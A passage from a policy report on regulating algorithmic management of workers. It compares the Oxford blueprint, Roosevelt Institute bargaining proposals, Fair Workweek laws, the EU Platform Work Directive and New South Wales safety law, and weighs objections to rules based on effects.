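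| 4. Information for representatives | Worker representatives get the same information, and individual data if the workers consent |
| 5. No automated dismissal | A person must be meaningfully involved in ending someone's employment |
| 6. Accurate decisions | Workers can get reasons, discuss the facts, ask for human review and have errors put right |
| 7. Consultation | Employers consult representatives about buying, setting up and changing systems |
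| 8. Yearly impact assessments | Employers assess effects on things like earnings, working time, access to work and health |

The blueprint defines its scope by the effect on working conditions and includes ordinary rule-based software. It also counts information "whether identifiable or not", so it could cover a footfall forecast used to organise staff, even if the forecast uses none of the personal data needed for the Colorado and California rules to apply.

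The second option would stop employers from relying on their "legitimate interests" to justify these systems, the ground on which France's highest administrative court accepted Amazon's scanner indicators. Amazon would have to show that each indicator was strictly necessary for the employment contract or met one of the other two grounds. It might be able to justify recording which item a worker stored, but probably not recording every ten-minute pause.

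A ban on automated dismissal achieves little if a manager can sign off on the software's list of workers to dismiss after ten minutes. But Adams-Prassl cites *SCHUFA*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision may still be automated if a person draws strongly on the software's output. A ban written with that ruling in mind could also cover dismissals that a manager approves after such a brief review.

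The yearly assessment is the option most likely to reveal the problem with the warning count, as long as the employer checks a sample of the year's flags. A less careful employer could just write that managers review all warnings.

Adams-Prassl gives an encouraging example of consultation at BT, a British telecommunications company, which designed a system for assigning repair jobs with input from the workers whose work it would organise. The system cut costs and let workers influence their schedules and respond to unexpected events. The project shows that worker involvement and efficiency can go together, though one success does not show that consultation usually works.

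### Bargaining over the software

The Roosevelt Institute wants American unions to negotiate similar protections in their contracts. It proposes joint committees of workers and managers, modelled partly on workplace safety committees, that would have the right to investigate a system independently. Every quarter, the employer would have to give the committee figures on the system's output for each type of decision and, where the law allows, for different demographic groups. The employer would also have to report how often workers' appeals succeed, which California's privacy rules do not require.

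A committee could examine choices that no individual right covers. In the shop, it could ask why head office allows one hour of labour for every six customers, or whether the program should divide a cut among four people instead of two. A worker with a right to an explanation can learn the reasons for these choices but cannot change them.

US federal law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, and the National Labor Relations Board held in 2024 that workplace surveillance technology can trigger this duty. But neither the board nor the Supreme Court has decided whether automated management as a whole does. In 1981 the Supreme Court adopted a test that weighs the benefits of bargaining against the burden on the business, and left automation to be judged case by case. A union could argue that the right to bargain over shift times means little if it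 can't also bargain over the algorithm that sets them.

States have limited power to settle this for private companies, because federal law leaves much of the bargaining process to employers and unions. But states can set minimum standards for all workers and extend bargaining rights for public employees, which the institute suggests doing by amending four California laws. California's No Robo Bosses Act, a 2026 bill, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The bill was still pending when the institute wrote, before the governor signed the September law on discipline and dismissal mentioned earlier.

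The institute also proposes a public register of every automated management tool an employer uses. It would widen California's rules to cover any tool whose output an employer keeps, adds to a worker's profile, or later relies on as a material input to a covered decision. An idle-time flag from February would then come under the rules before it contributed to a dismissal in November.

Unions have negotiated over new technology for decades, although the institute admits that the agreements leave significant gaps. The approach also depends on workers having a union. Those without one would benefit from the register and the minimum standards, but not from the committees.

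### The objections

**Small firms.** Duties that depend on effects fall mostly on employers, and a shop with ten staff has no legal department to handle them. A franchise that buys compliance software can still break the law. Some duties take much longer than others. A payroll program can compare average hours with an estimate in a few seconds, while a yearly impact assessment could take a shop owner several days. It would be sensible to require only the comparison from small firms and keep the full assessment for larger ones.

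Premium pay may discourage managers from offering last-minute shifts that some workers want. A lawyer interviewed by Lynn and colleagues worried that an employer might owe premium pay even to a worker who asked to leave early and was still paid for the full shift. Exceptions for changes that workers agree to would solve this, but they would also give managers a reason to pressure workers into agreeing. Legislators therefore have to accept some lost flexibility or some evasion. A narrower exception, for requests that a worker sends before the manager proposes any change, might reduce both.

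In New South Wales, "an algorithm" could include something as trivial as a formula that sorts staff by surname. This breadth matters more for disclosure than for a safety duty, because sorting names is unlikely to hurt anyone but could still require a notice. The Oxford blueprint lists eleven kinds of information that a notice could include, so an employer with six small tools might have to send everyone 66 items at least once a year. Adams-Prassl wants notices to be concise and warns against overloading people, but a notice with that many items would be hard to keep concise. Requiring a notice only for tools that can change hours, pay, workload or employment would help.

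A shop may have to cut workers' hours because it has lost customers, and a rule based on effects treats this the same as a cut caused by a careless software setting. That is a good reason not to ban such cuts, but a weaker reason not to require an explanation, since an employer with an obvious reason can give it in a sentence.

A clear trigger does not help if nobody enforces the rule. Fair Workweek agencies struggle with inconsistent data, New South Wales has not brought its main duties into force, and most EU countries missed the directive's deadline. Rules that let workers see a breach on their payslips would depend less on inspectors, though workers who fear losing more shifts may still not complain.

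### Coverage of the three examples

None of the existing laws covers all three of the report's main examples well.

| Rule | The shop's forecast | The three warnings | The labour-cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Workweek laws | Late changes, but not a cut announced in time | Not covered | Late changes to the rota, but not the lapsed contract |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Not covered, because the staff are ordinary employees | Covered only on a platform, where a human must decide on dismissal | Not covered |
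| New South Wales safety law | Excessive workload for those still on shift | Metrics that endanger health, but not unfair dismissal as such | Covered if the work it allocates creates a health risk |
| Oxford blueprint (a proposal) | Disclosure, consultation and yearly assessment | The same, plus reasons, correction and a human decision | The same as for the warnings, whatever the vendor intended |

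The blueprint does best partly because it is a proposal, so no legislature has yet had to add exceptions or pay for inspectors. A law that required only two of the blueprint's elements, an explanation for any large fall in hours and a check on the evidence before a dismissal, would still cover the main loss in each example and would cost employers much less.

The risk tiers would still be needed alongside rules based on effects, because those rules mostly apply after a worker has lost something, and an employer cannot easily find a fault inside a program it bought. If an attendance system wrongly marks night workers as absent, it is better for the vendor to discover this in testing than for forty employers to discover it through disputes. High-risk status can require that testing, and a rule based on effects also makes the employer answer for what happens in its own workplace.

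Rules based on effects could, however, handle some cases that risk tiers handle badly. A worker could ask why they had lost 16 hours of work without regulators first having to settle whether a rota is a decision or whether a manager's instruction changed an agent's purpose. Employers' explanations could also help regulators apply the tiers. If 200 shops using the same "workflow" program all had to explain sharp falls in hours, an authority would have good reason to ask the vendor why the program was not classified as high-risk.
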